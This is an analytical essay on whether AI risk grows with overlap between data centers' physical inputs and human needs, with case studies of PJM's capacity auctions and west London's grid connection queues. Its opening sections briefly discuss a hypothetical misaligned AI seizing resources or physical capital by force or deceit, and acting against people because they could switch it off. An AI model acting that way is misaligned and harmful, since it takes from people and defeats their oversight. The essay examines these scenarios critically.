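# Does the risk from advanced AI depend on how far its physical inputs overlap with human needs?

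## What the claim says and how a case can test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on physical equipment, most of it in data centers, which are buildings full of computers and the machinery that powers and cools them. Building and running a data center takes electricity, land, metals, specialized chips and often large amounts of water. People use nearly all of these too, at home or through the farms and factories that supply them. Some writers on AI infer from this that the more AI's needs overlap with people's, the more conflict or harm will follow.

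### A warning and a reassurance

The claim is usually made either as a warning that AI and people will fight over scarce energy, land or minerals, or as a reassurance that an AI whose needs differed from ours would leave us alone.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka ask which taxes and transfers could spread the gains from AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In one of their scenarios, AI systems keep the income from their own work and invest it, so an AI economy grows alongside the human one. This arrangement lasts only while the AI respects human property rights. They warn that two economies on a finite planet may come into conflict over "scarce resources such as energy, land or minerals", and that a sufficiently capable AI might then disregard those rights and take all the physical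 capital (machines, buildings, computers) for itself. In a footnote, they exempt an AI economy that operates entirely in space from this warning.

The warning takes up one sentence of the paper, and the equations do not bear on it. Growiec and colleagues assume in their analysis that people avoid an AI takeover. They also allow that AI might seize everything "for any other reason", without a conflict over inputs, which weakens the reassurance. The paper is good evidence that economists take the claim seriously, but it does not settle whether the claim is true.

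The warning and the reassurance can fail separately. Heavy overlap with little harm would count against the warning. Harm that arose with little overlap, or from some other cause, would count against the reassurance. For example, an AI might act against people because they could switch it off, whatever it runs on. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources, which is also a reason to doubt that an AI's needs would stay separate from ours.

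### What data centers take in

AI runs mainly on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Operators pack these chips tightly into racks of servers. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that by 2027 one advanced rack, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

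Almost all of that power turns into heat, which would ruin the chips if it weren't removed. Operators can remove it with fans and refrigeration, which takes more electricity, or by evaporating water, which takes less electricity but more water. The choice of cooling method therefore shifts part of the demand between electricity and water, both of which people also need. Engineers measure the electrical overhead with power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The best large sites reach 1.1 to 1.2, according to the IEA, and older ones 1.5 to 1.7. A site at 1.6 uses 60 kilowatt-hours on cooling, power conversion and other overhead for every 100 its computers use, compared with 20 at a site at 1.2.

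*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) reviews what developers look for in a site. Power matters most, followed closely by fiber-optic connections. Cooling a large facility can take hundreds of thousands to millions of gallons of water a day. Drought has made developers pay more attention to water, but access to power frequently outweighs it, so many new campuses are in places already short of water. Developers also want cheap land with room to expand, some of which would otherwise be used for crops or housing.

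Metals go into the wiring, transformers and power electronics. The chips come from a small number of factories with exacting needs, including helium to cool the manufacturing equipment. The IEA knows of no equally good substitute for helium in making advanced AI chips.

Total electricity use can only be estimated, because data on the industry are patchy. The IEA estimates that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before. World consumption that year was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026), so data centers used about 1.7 percent of it. The agency's spring projection for 2030 was 950 TWh, or around 3 percent of world demand. Its November projection is roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double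 by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

AI accounts for only part of these totals. The IEA approximates that part by using the consumption of "AI-focused" data centers, which have large numbers of accelerators. Their consumption rose by 50 percent in 2025, and the agency expects it to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh. That projection implies that AI-focused sites used a little under a third of all data-center electricity in 2025, or about 0.5 percent of the world's electricity. By 2030 they would use about half of the data-center total. These shares are rough because some AI runs in ordinary data centers and AI-focused sites can do other work.

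AI's energy use has kept growing despite better efficiency. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and Google estimated in 2025 that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours. But generating a video, or having an AI agent plan and carry out a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer, and the IEA adds that people use AI more as it gets cheaper.

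World averages also don't show where the load is concentrated. Going by the IEA's figures, data centers accounted for roughly a twelfth of the growth in world electricity use in 2025, but half of the growth in the United States (*Global Energy Review*, 2026). The agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that US consumption will rise by close to 2 percent in 2026, led by data centers, air conditioning and industry. Electricity travels only as far as the lines that carry it, so the load that matters to a household is the one on its own grid.

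### Overlap, rivalry and scarcity

The claim that AI and people need the same things mixes several ideas. One is input overlap, the degree to which AI and people draw on the same physical inputs. A restaurant and the family that lives above it have high input overlap because their water, gas and power come through the same mains.

Overlap deprives people of an input only when there is rival use, meaning that one party's use of a unit leaves less for anyone else. An egg used in an omelet downstairs is no longer available to the people upstairs, whereas the cook and the family can all listen to the same radio program.

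The loss matters more if the thing is a necessity, something people cannot go without for long, such as food, drinking water, shelter or household power. Whether an input is a necessity can depend on how it is used. Tap water is a necessity for drinking but a convenience for watering the lawn.

Supply response is how much, and how fast, supply grows when demand and prices rise. The supply of AI inputs mostly grows slowly, like a town's theater seats, which may take years to add, rather than its bread, which bakers can make more of by the next morning. The IEA gives average delivery times of two to three years for transformers and around five years for gas turbines. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, and the wait for a grid connection can reach five to ten years in many jurisdictions.

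Ma tried to measure the supply response directly by estimating how much generating capacity US counties added after their first data center, using data from 2010 to 2024. Little changed in the first two years. The estimate jumped in the third, which fits the time needed to build and connect a power plant, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. The association was strongly positive in the West and negative in the Northeast. County figures may miss part of the response because a plant several counties away can serve the same data center.

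When supply cannot keep up with demand, the allocation rule determines who gets what is available. The rule may be a price, a queue, a permit, a treaty or force. For example, with the same number of cars and parking spaces on a crowded street, a meter gives the spaces to those willing to pay, a resident permit gives them to the neighbors, and with neither they go to whoever arrives first.

A price rule tends to suit data-center operators. The IEA puts the capital cost of a cutting-edge AI data center, including equipment, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. At eight cents a kilowatt-hour, one kilowatt of continuous power costs about $700 a year. An operator who has already spent that much on capital can afford a doubling of the power price far more easily than a poor household can.

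### Conflict, deprivation and seizure

Arguments about AI and resources can concern three different problems. Political conflict means people quarrel with one another over AI's inputs, whether in council meetings, in court or between governments. Deprivation means people have to go without necessities. Seizure means AI systems take resources by force or deceit.

These have different causes, so evidence for one is not evidence for another. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 US data-center projects with an estimated investment of $98 billion were blocked or delayed, according to figures that the IEA cites as a sign of local opposition. This is evidence of considerable political conflict, but it does not establish that anyone had lost water or power. Where residents stop a project before construction, their protest may prevent a shortage.

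If wages fell far enough, people could be deprived of land or energy because higher bidders bought it in ordinary lawful sales, without any protest or any AI breaking a rule. The usual account of seizure starts with a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. That system would also have to be capable enough to overcome human resistance. A company's purchase of a town's water to cool its servers is not evidence for or against the existence of such a system, however much water it buys.

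Researchers who catalog AI risks list these dangers separately. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts judged 24 AI risks in late 2025, with separate entries for "Environmental harm" and "AI misalignment". It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer in several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their ratings. Assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 12 percent for environmental harm and 9 percent for misalignment. One participant expected large models and their infrastructure to keep consuming energy and causing "resource pressure". A reader could accept that prediction and still think misalignment a negligible risk, or reject it and think misalignment a serious one.

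Little can be concluded from the gap between 12 and 9 percent. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so the two percentages may describe very different events. The experts also rated the likelihood only of risks within their own expertise, so the percentages may come from partly different groups of people. Saeri and colleagues took the list of 24 risks from an earlier classification, so the separation itself was not a finding.

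### Five questions for each case

Cases as different as a county's water supply and a thought experiment about future AI are hard to compare without asking the same questions about each.

1. Is it the same unit of the same input? Water that cools servers in Iceland leaves no less for Arizona. Even on one grid, a kilowatt-hour at three in the morning is no substitute for the one a household needs on a hot evening, and a data center cooled with treated wastewater may leave the drinking supply alone.
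2. Is it a necessity? Here the use counts as well as the substance. An input may also matter at one remove, as fertilizer does for food.
3. Can supply grow in time? "In time" means before people go without, or face prices they cannot pay.
4. What is the allocation rule? Someone wrote most such rules and can change them, so the answer should include who that is.
5. What harm or conflict followed? The answer has to name the outcome (political conflict, deprivation or seizure) and ask how much of it AI's demand caused, since droughts, fuel prices and old pipes cause trouble too.

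If the warning is right, cases with more overlap should show more harm. If cases with similar overlap end differently because supply grew in only some of them, or because the rules differed, then overlap explains less than the warning assumes. For example, data centers that share a grid with households can raise or lower electricity prices. The IEA explains in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, its summary of the 2026 findings, that new demand can force new investment and push prices up on a grid with little spare capacity, but can make fuller use of existing plants and bring prices down on a grid with surplus capacity.

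A handful of cases cannot show how often overlap leads to harm. The well-documented ones probably lean toward harm, because reporters and researchers go where trouble has broken out. One clear counterexample can still refute the view that overlap always brings deprivation, or the view that harm never occurs without overlap. For AI far more capable than today's, the last question has no observed answer yet, so we can only examine the argument and identify which answers to the other four questions it assumes.

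## Electricity prices on the largest US grid

PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, runs the high-voltage grid and wholesale power markets for more than 67 million people in the District of Columbia and all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. It covers much of Virginia, the state with the most data centers. Homes and data centers in the region draw on the same power plants at the same times, so their input overlap is very high. The price of capacity, one part of what both pay for power, has risen about elevenfold since 2024.

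### How the auction works

Power plants earn money from the electricity they sell. In PJM they also receive a capacity price, a separate payment for promising to be available when demand peaks. Some plants run for only a few hours a year, and their owners might close them without this payment.

PJM buys these promises in an auction that it normally holds three years before the "delivery year", which runs from June to May. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, describe the process in detail. In outline, it works like this:

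1. PJM forecasts the highest hourly demand of the delivery year from past use, weather and economic trends. Utilities report large new users that the models would miss, and most of the expected data-center demand enters the forecast this way.
2. PJM adds a reserve. It simulates the year 40,300 times, with different weather and plant failures, to find how much spare capacity would limit shortages to an average of one day in ten years. For 2028/29 the answer was 20 percent above peak demand.
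3. PJM credits each plant only with the output it is likely to deliver when the grid is under most strain, which can be well below its maximum.
4. Plant owners offer their capacity at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and the point where supply meets its demand curve sets one price, which every accepted plant receives.
5. Each company that sells electricity to homes and businesses pays that price for all the capacity its customers need, and recovers the money from them.

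The demand curve is steep. According to Lahvis and colleagues, the price stays at its maximum until PJM has 99 percent of the capacity it needs, then drops to half the maximum at 101.5 percent and to zero at 106 percent. PJM needed about 156,000 megawatts (MW) for 2028/29, so the fall from the maximum price to zero would span roughly 11,000 MW. A rise of a few percent in the demand forecast can therefore multiply the price.

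Because there is a single price, everyone then pays the increase. Suppose existing customers need 100 MW at $30 per megawatt per day, or $3,000 in total. A new data center needs another 3 MW, which pushes the price to $270. The data center pays $810 a day for its own capacity, but the existing customers now pay $27,000 a day for the same 100 MW. Most of that money goes to plants that were already running.

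### Prices since 2024

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results of each auction, along with simulations of what the price would have been without a cap.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Price without cap (simulated) | Price times capacity bought | Reserve target | Reserve obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | no cap | $2.2 billion | 17.7% | 20.4% |
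| 2025/26 | $269.92 | no cap | $14.7 billion | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.7% |

After the first jump, PJM worked with the region's governors and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, to set a price cap and floor for four auctions. The three held so far have all ended at the cap. The cap varies slightly from year to year because PJM recalculates it from the expected reliability of a reference plant.

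PJM's July 2026 auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needed, or a little over 4 percent. The auction for 2027/28 had also fallen short, by about 6,500 MW. PJM (2026) said that such a shortage would mean running the grid with thinner reserves and more risk, but would not necessarily mean failing to meet demand.

Few new plants have come in response to high prices, which are meant to attract them. The auction for 2026/27 brought in 2,668 MW of new or upgraded capacity, the next one 774 MW and the July 2026 auction 525 MW, according to Power Magazine. The supply owners offered in July still grew by 3,447 MW, mainly because PJM credited existing plants with more reliable output and because fewer owners held capacity back. Lahvis and colleagues blame the weak supply response on permits, siting and equipment shortages. They also blame the auction itself, because a price fixed for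 one year is a poor basis for investing in a plant that takes years to build and decades to pay off, especially while PJM keeps reconsidering its rules.

In PJM's simulation, the July auction without the cap would have cost $13.3 billion more and secured only 77 MW more, so higher prices alone could have added little capacity at such short notice. The simulation reuses the offers that owners made under the cap, so it does not account for what they might have offered, or started to build years earlier, if they had expected higher prices. PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment.

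### How much of the cost comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimates the effect of data centers by comparing each auction's actual charges with what they would have been if the demand forecast had included no existing or expected data centers. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion, or 38.2 percent, of the July auction's $16.4 billion in charges to data centers. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46.2 percent of the $63.6 billion total that Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*.

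The $29.4 billion is the increase in everyone's charges, including the data centers' own. It covers data centers of every kind, many of which do little or no AI work. Some customers avoid part of the increase because their suppliers own power plants or signed fixed-price contracts, which is why PJM says the $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers.

The comparison also covers only one auction at a time. If nobody had built data centers for the past ten years, owners might have closed more of the old plants, which would have made capacity scarcer. The monitor's estimate is therefore good evidence of how the extra demand affected these auctions, given the plants available, but weaker evidence of what electricity would cost without data centers.

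### What a household pays

The charge is the capacity price multiplied by the amount of capacity a customer needs. Suppose a household accounts for 3 kilowatts (0.003 MW) of its supplier's obligation. A small apartment would account for less, and a large air-conditioned house for more.

At $325 per megawatt-day, the household's share is 97.5 cents a day, or about $29.70 a month. At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, it was about $2.60 a month, so the increase is $27 a month, or roughly $325 a year. If data centers account for 38.2 percent of the charge, as the monitor estimates for the latest auction, their part is about $11 a month. At the simulated price without a cap, the household would pay over $50 a month for capacity.

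Electricity bills also rose. The average bill in New Jersey was about 17 to 20 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024, which Lahvis and colleagues attribute partly to capacity prices. Utility Dive reported that FirstEnergy, which owns several utilities in the region, told FERC to expect bill increases of 11 to 20 percent after the first price jump. Bills cover the electricity itself and the wires as well as capacity, so data centers cannot account for the whole rise.

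### Evidence that data centers lowered rates

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimating that data centers slightly reduced US residential electricity rates from 2015 to 2024. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute for the power industry.

A simple comparison of electricity prices in states with many data centers and states with few could mislead. Developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make data centers appear to lower prices. Developers may also favor utilities that connect them quickly, and those utilities may charge more because they have spent more on their networks.

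To get around this, Watten and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that affects where data centers go but should not otherwise affect electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state, which could not have been a response to today's electricity prices. Data centers locate near fiber-optic cables, which tend to run along these highways. The highways also shaped where people and businesses settled, so the analysis adjusts for each state's population and economic output.

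The paper's main estimate is that 10 percent more data-center capacity lowered average residential rates by about 0.4 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 0.1 to 1.2 percent. The average residential customer lived in a state where capacity grew by 160 percent from 2019 to 2024, and the paper estimates that this growth lowered rates by 6 percent. That figure uses the estimate for the whole decade. The estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large, which would make the fall just under 3 percent.

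The highway plan predicts the location of data centers only loosely, which makes it a weak instrument. It scored 7.9 on the standard test of strength in the main analysis, and researchers usually want at least 10. Watten and colleagues therefore used a second test that remains valid with weak instruments, and it still ruled out an increase in rates. The instrument was much stronger for 2019 to 2024, with a score of 21.6.

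A greater worry is that highways may affect electricity prices in ways other than through data centers. For example, a large, thinly populated state has both long highways and long power lines. Following each state over time would normally remove such lasting differences, but the 1947 highway plan never changes, so the analysis has to compare different states within a region and rely on its adjustments. Ordinary comparisons without the instrument found effects close to zero. It seems safer to conclude that data centers did not noticeably raise average residential rates in those years than to rely on the size of the estimated reduction.

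### When new demand lowers prices and when it raises them

Much of the cost of a power system is fixed. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to own and maintain, however much electricity flows through it. If customers use a billion kilowatt-hours a year, the fixed cost comes to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center uses another 100 million kilowatt-hours and needs no new equipment, that falls to about 9.1 cents. Households then pay less because the data center pays part of the fixed cost.

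New equipment does not necessarily change this, because new plants can produce power more cheaply than old ones. In Watten and colleagues' model, a lasting rise in demand lowers average prices if nothing limits construction and one more unit of electricity, including the capacity to back it up, costs less than the current average.

In PJM's recent auctions, construction was limited and capacity was expensive. Watten and colleagues warn that supply limits could reverse their result. They list several that already affect the United States: a backlog of gas turbine orders, scarce transformers, tariffs on solar panels, and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects. Demand is also growing faster than in the years they studied. Data centers used about 4.5 percent of US electricity in 2024, and EPRI projects 9 to 17 percent by 2030.

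The study and the market monitor disagree largely because they cover different years. The study's data end in 2024, before PJM's customers began paying the $269.92 price in June 2025. The study therefore includes none of the four expensive delivery years that account for all of the monitor's $29.4 billion.

PJM charges the same capacity price in New Jersey as in Virginia unless the power lines between them are congested, so a data center in Virginia can raise bills in New Jersey. A comparison between states doesn't detect a cost that falls on all of them equally. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighboring states, but the highway plan was too weak an instrument for that test to be of much use. Even with data from 2025 and 2026, their method could miss part of data centers' effect on bills in PJM.

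### Paying for demand that may not arrive

Because the auctions take place years ahead, what customers pay depends on how much power PJM expects data centers to use. In its 2026 forecast, PJM expected summer peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts that year to 183 in 2030 and 222 in 2036. S&P Global (2026) found that these growth rates were the highest in any PJM forecast since 2016.

In July 2026 Exelon, which owns several utilities, lowered its total for projects it considered highly likely from 18 gigawatts to 11. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, cited this cut in its letter to PJM, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), as a sign that the 2026 forecast was too high. The office also noted that PJM would normally finish its next forecast in February 2027, two months after it was due to run another auction using the old one.

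The change is clearest in PJM's plan for an emergency purchase, which it calls a "reliability backstop". In July, PJM asked FERC for permission to buy the 6,831 MW it had failed to get in the auction. By early November, utilities had lowered their forecasts for large users so much that the purchase might be as small as 630 MW, according to Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Without any new power plants, the planned purchase would have shrunk by more than 90 percent in about three months.

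Customers would probably not have paid less in July if the forecast had been lower. With a shortage of only 630 MW, PJM would have had about 99.6 percent of the capacity it needed. The demand curve is still close to its maximum at that point, so the price would probably have reached the cap anyway. PJM's chief executive made a similar argument about the next auction, telling the Maryland office that only a substantial cut in the forecast would bring the price below the cap and that a smaller correction would not affect bills (Mills, 2026). The first price jump, however, came in the 2025/26 auction, which had no cap, so an error in that forecast could have affected the price directly.

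Forecast errors would be more expensive in the emergency purchase, because its contracts can last up to 15 years. PJM's amended plan of October 29 allows an average price of up to $555 per megawatt-day (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026), almost exactly the price in PJM's simulation of an auction without a cap. At that maximum, 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or nearly $21 billion over 15 years, while 630 MW would cost about $1.9 billion over 15 years. In comments on the original plan, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) objected that utilities had prepared their projections for a single delivery year and that the state's regulator had not checked them.

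Overestimating demand can also undo the savings that Watten and colleagues describe. If utilities build for data centers that never open, other customers must cover the fixed costs. To prevent this, Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought minimum bills or long-term contracts from large new users. PJM now requires large projects to make financial and other firm commitments before it counts them as certain demand. It has also hired a consulting firm to produce an independent forecast.

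### Is the auction to blame?

Several critics think the auction's design did more damage than the data centers. Greene and Willey of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argue in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* (2026) that PJM has come to depend too much on short-term prices. More long-term contracts would leave fewer customers exposed when one auction goes badly.

The Joint Consumer Advocates, a group from several states, complained to FERC that prices for 2025/26 had set records even though there was enough supply. PJM's figures support the claim about supply, since it obtained a reserve of 18.5 percent against a target of 17.8 percent. The Maryland consumer advocate's office separately put the overcharge at $5 billion. The group objected, among other things, that PJM had left the plants it pays to stay open for reliability out of the auction, which made supply look scarcer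 than it was. PJM has since changed this, and in July 2026 it entered such plants at a price of zero.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, blame the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They rebuilt it and estimate that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells a competing energy model, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with PJM's. The market monitor, which has no such interest, also disputes how PJM's model treats cold weather. PJM's simulations draw on past winter storms in which many gas plants failed. The monitor argues that those failures may no longer be a good guide, because PJM now runs the grid more cautiously and calls on plants earlier. PJM replies that there is too little evidence that the danger of many plants failing at once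 has gone.

Data centers share responsibility for the high cost of capacity, even though the auction's rules also affect it. The price cap cut the cost of the July auction by almost half, from what would have been $29.7 billion to $16.4 billion, for the same demand and nearly the same capacity. The cap had such a large effect only because capacity was scarce, and data-center demand was a large part of the reason for the scarcity. The auction for 2024/25, when reserves were plentiful, produced a price of $28.92.

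The market monitor would keep the main capacity auction but take data centers out of it and buy their capacity separately. Data-center companies would pay the full price of the plants they need, and other customers would pay for the capacity needed to meet the remaining demand. PJM's amended plan for an emergency purchase moves in this direction because it would charge suppliers according to the growth in large users' demand. State regulators would still have to prevent those suppliers from passing the charges on to households, as PJM acknowledged when it first proposed the plan (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

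In March 2026 the White House issued a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which seven major technology companies signed amid public concern about data centers' effect on electricity bills. The pledge does not by itself change PJM's auction, where everyone still pays the same price for capacity. Changing that would require new market rules approved by FERC.

### The dispute over the December 2026 auction

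FERC has been reluctant to approve PJM's plans as written. On September 29 it accepted most of the emergency purchase but suspended it for five months, mainly over who should pay. The commission's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). PJM now hopes to take bids in March 2027 and announce the results in May.

PJM was due to hold its next regular auction, for 2029/30, on December 9, 2026. In November, consumer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to wait until it could remove doubtful data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM's board refused, saying that a late postponement would disrupt the market and that the price cap already protected customers.

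The advocates of Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio then asked FERC to intervene. They wanted a separate auction for data centers and warned that FERC might be unable to refund customers after the regular auction. PJM's lawyers replied that FERC could not settle such a large change in an emergency case less than two weeks before the auction. Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reported on December 2 that the request was still pending.

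The present cap covers four auctions, and the December auction is the last. If it goes ahead and ends at the cap, as Mills expects, capacity prices will stay near their current level until May 2030. Prices after that depend on whether PJM and FERC extend the cap and how many of the expected data centers open. The simulated price of about $555 is roughly what customers might face if the cap expires and capacity remains as scarce.

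### Blackouts and disconnections

The documented outcomes so far are higher bills and a political conflict over who should pay them. Neither is evidence that anyone has gone without electricity. PJM met its reserve target for the current year, 2026/27. The first delivery year for which it is short of capacity begins in June 2027, so the shortages could not yet have caused a blackout.

A study by the consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission modeled a range of possible futures for the grid. In the worst, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times the standard of one day in ten years, according to *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026). That scenario assumes continued growth in data centers, but recent cuts in utilities' forecasts make that growth less certain.

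A shortage would not necessarily reach households. The market monitor has complained to FERC that PJM is connecting data centers it cannot serve reliably, and that PJM will eventually have to cut off either those data centers or other customers. PJM is working on rules that would let new data centers connect sooner if they agreed to use less power during shortages.

Households can also lose power because they cannot pay for it. An extra $27 a month is a serious problem for some families, and average bills do not show how many fell behind on payments. To find out whether capacity prices have caused households to lose power, researchers would need to compare disconnections for unpaid bills before and after June 2025 and separate the effect of capacity prices from that of other rising costs.

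## Homes and data centers waiting for the same grid connection

A country can have enough power plants and still be unable to supply a new building with electricity, because the cables and transformers nearby have no spare capacity. This happened in 2022 in Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow, three boroughs of west London. Data centers had reserved most of what was available, and housing developers who applied after them faced waits of up to 13 years.

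### The warning of 2022

In April 2022, affordable-housing developers in west London warned that Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks (SSEN), which owns the local network, had quoted them connection dates in the 2030s. In July the Greater London Authority, the mayor's administration, alerted developers and boroughs to the problem. Its *West London Electrical Capacity Constraints* (2022) attributed the delays to a rush of data centers along the M4 motorway, where fiber-optic cables run toward the Atlantic. Their requests had used up the area's remaining capacity for the rest of the decade, and the latest quotes ran to 2035. The delays affected connections above about 1 megavolt-ampere (MVA), roughly 1 MW. Smaller ones, such as developments of fewer than 25 homes, could still go ahead case by case.

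Developers built more than 5,000 homes in the three boroughs in 2019–20, almost 11 percent of the new-homes pipeline, according to The National (2022). Some newspapers called the delays a ban on new housing. In August the authority denied there was a ban but said some homes would be delayed.

City AM's *Developers warned* quoted the authority as blaming both batteries and data centers, but batteries turned out to matter little. By November, National Grid, which then owned and ran the high-voltage transmission network, had contracts for more than 3 GW of data centers in the area but only two battery projects.

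The warning came four months before ChatGPT was released, so few of these data centers can have been planned for the kind of AI that now drives demand. The case is evidence of what happens when large data centers of any kind compete with housing for a grid connection.

### How a connection queue works

A connection queue is the list of projects waiting for permission and equipment to join the grid. In west London it worked like this:

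1. **Application.** A developer tells the network company where it wants to connect and how much power it will need at peak. It can ask for a rough quote or a feasibility study first.
2. **Study.** Engineers add the request to existing use and to everything the company has already promised, then check whether any cable or transformer would overload. Large requests also affect the transmission network, which has a queue of its own.
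3. **Reservation.** The company quotes a price and a date. The developer has no place in the queue until it accepts the quote, which costs money. From the connection date, the company then treats the full amount as taken, even if the site will need years to reach it.
4. **Upgrade.** If the network is too small, the developer waits for new equipment. Transmission upgrades take longest, partly because engineers can switch off only a little of the grid at a time to work on it.

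SSEN served customers in the order they joined the queue, as its license from Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, required. This rule favors developers who can commit money early. The Greater London Authority acknowledged that accepting a quote might not fit a project's timetable, a particular problem for a housing developer still looking for funding or planning permission.

### One large request ahead of many small ones

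Suppose a substation has 100 MW to spare. A data center reserves 90 MW, and then 20 housing developers ask for 1 MW each, enough for 500 homes that each use 2 kW at peak. The first ten developments take the remaining 10 MW. The other ten, with 5,000 homes in total, have to wait for a bigger substation.

If the data center had applied last, all 10,000 homes could have connected, and the data center could have had 80 MW immediately and the last 10 MW after the upgrade. The substation is 10 MW short in both cases, but the order of the applications determines whether 5,000 homes wait or the data center opens with a ninth less power than it requested.

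Two kilowatts per home is a generous allowance. *London data centres use 750,000 homes' worth of electricity* (Elton, 2026) puts the peak demand of London's 99 data centers at about 760 MW, or about 1 kilowatt for each of those 750,000 homes. At that rate, the waiting list in the example would be 10,000 homes long.

The reservation can also be much larger than the data center's actual use. If the data center draws only 30 MW in its first few years, 60 MW sits idle, six times what the waiting homes need. If nobody ever builds it, all 90 MW sits idle until someone cancels the reservation.

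### Data centers that may never be built

According to Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation on connection rules, the queue of electricity users with connection offers in Great Britain grew from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025. About 73 GW of that was for some 315 data centers, compared with a peak demand of 45 GW for the whole country.

*Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) compares the queue with official figures for existing data centres, which total about 2 GW. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid, expects 8.7 GW by 2036. If that is right, less than a tenth of the queue will have connected by then.

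Ofgem estimates that building every data center in the queue would cost £693 billion, or about 23 percent of a year's national income. By comparison, the four largest technology companies were expected to spend around $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026.

Ofgem calls a project speculative if it has no credible customer, or if its developer doesn't seem willing and able to finish it. Such projects can still be profitable, because joining the queue is cheap and land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than land without. Some firms specialize in assembling such sites and selling them. A firm with ten sites may need to sell only one to make a profit, so it can afford to keep the other nine in the queue.

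A developer who really intends to build also has reason to apply more than once. Any one site may fail to get land, permission or power, so a company that wants one 90 MW data center might apply in three places and add 270 MW to the queue. The extra applications make connections scarcer, which raises the value of holding one and encourages more applications. At least 9 GW of the data centers in the transmission queue between May 2024 and August 2025 had begun as applications for batteries.

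Ofgem infers from these incentives that a "material volume" of the queue is speculative, but it does not say how much. The gap between 73 GW and 2 GW is a poor measure of the speculative share, because serious projects also get stuck. Data centers wait up to eight years for a connection, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026). GridteamAI attributes the lack of building to the price of power. Very large business users in the UK paid about twice the median of 14 European countries in late 2025.

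### How west London's homes got their connections

SSEN started by checking its queue for projects that were making no progress. The Greater London Authority's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints Update* of November 2022 reports that this audit removed more than 200 MVA of requests. By comparison, SSEN had recently offered housing developers in the area connections totalling about 147 MVA. But the audit did little for housing at first, because the freed capacity had to go to whoever was next in the queue.

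A rule change helped more. SSEN and National Grid agreed that a development could go ahead without waiting for the transmission upgrade if it needed less than 1 MVA, or added less than 1 MVA a year. At 2 kilowatts per home, that is enough for about 500 new homes a year. This suits housing developers, who usually build in stages, but a 90 MW data center would take 90 years to connect at that rate. SSEN reviewed 66 housing customers and found that 42 could now connect. Another 22 still faced limits on the local network, and two were too large for the new rule.

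By March 2024, the staged connections totaled only 10.5 MVA, according to the Greater London Authority's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints* (2024). The authority knew of 12,579 homes that had secured a connection, 7,823 of them with its help, and another 3,889 that had planning permission but no connection. The network companies then raised the 1 MVA limit.

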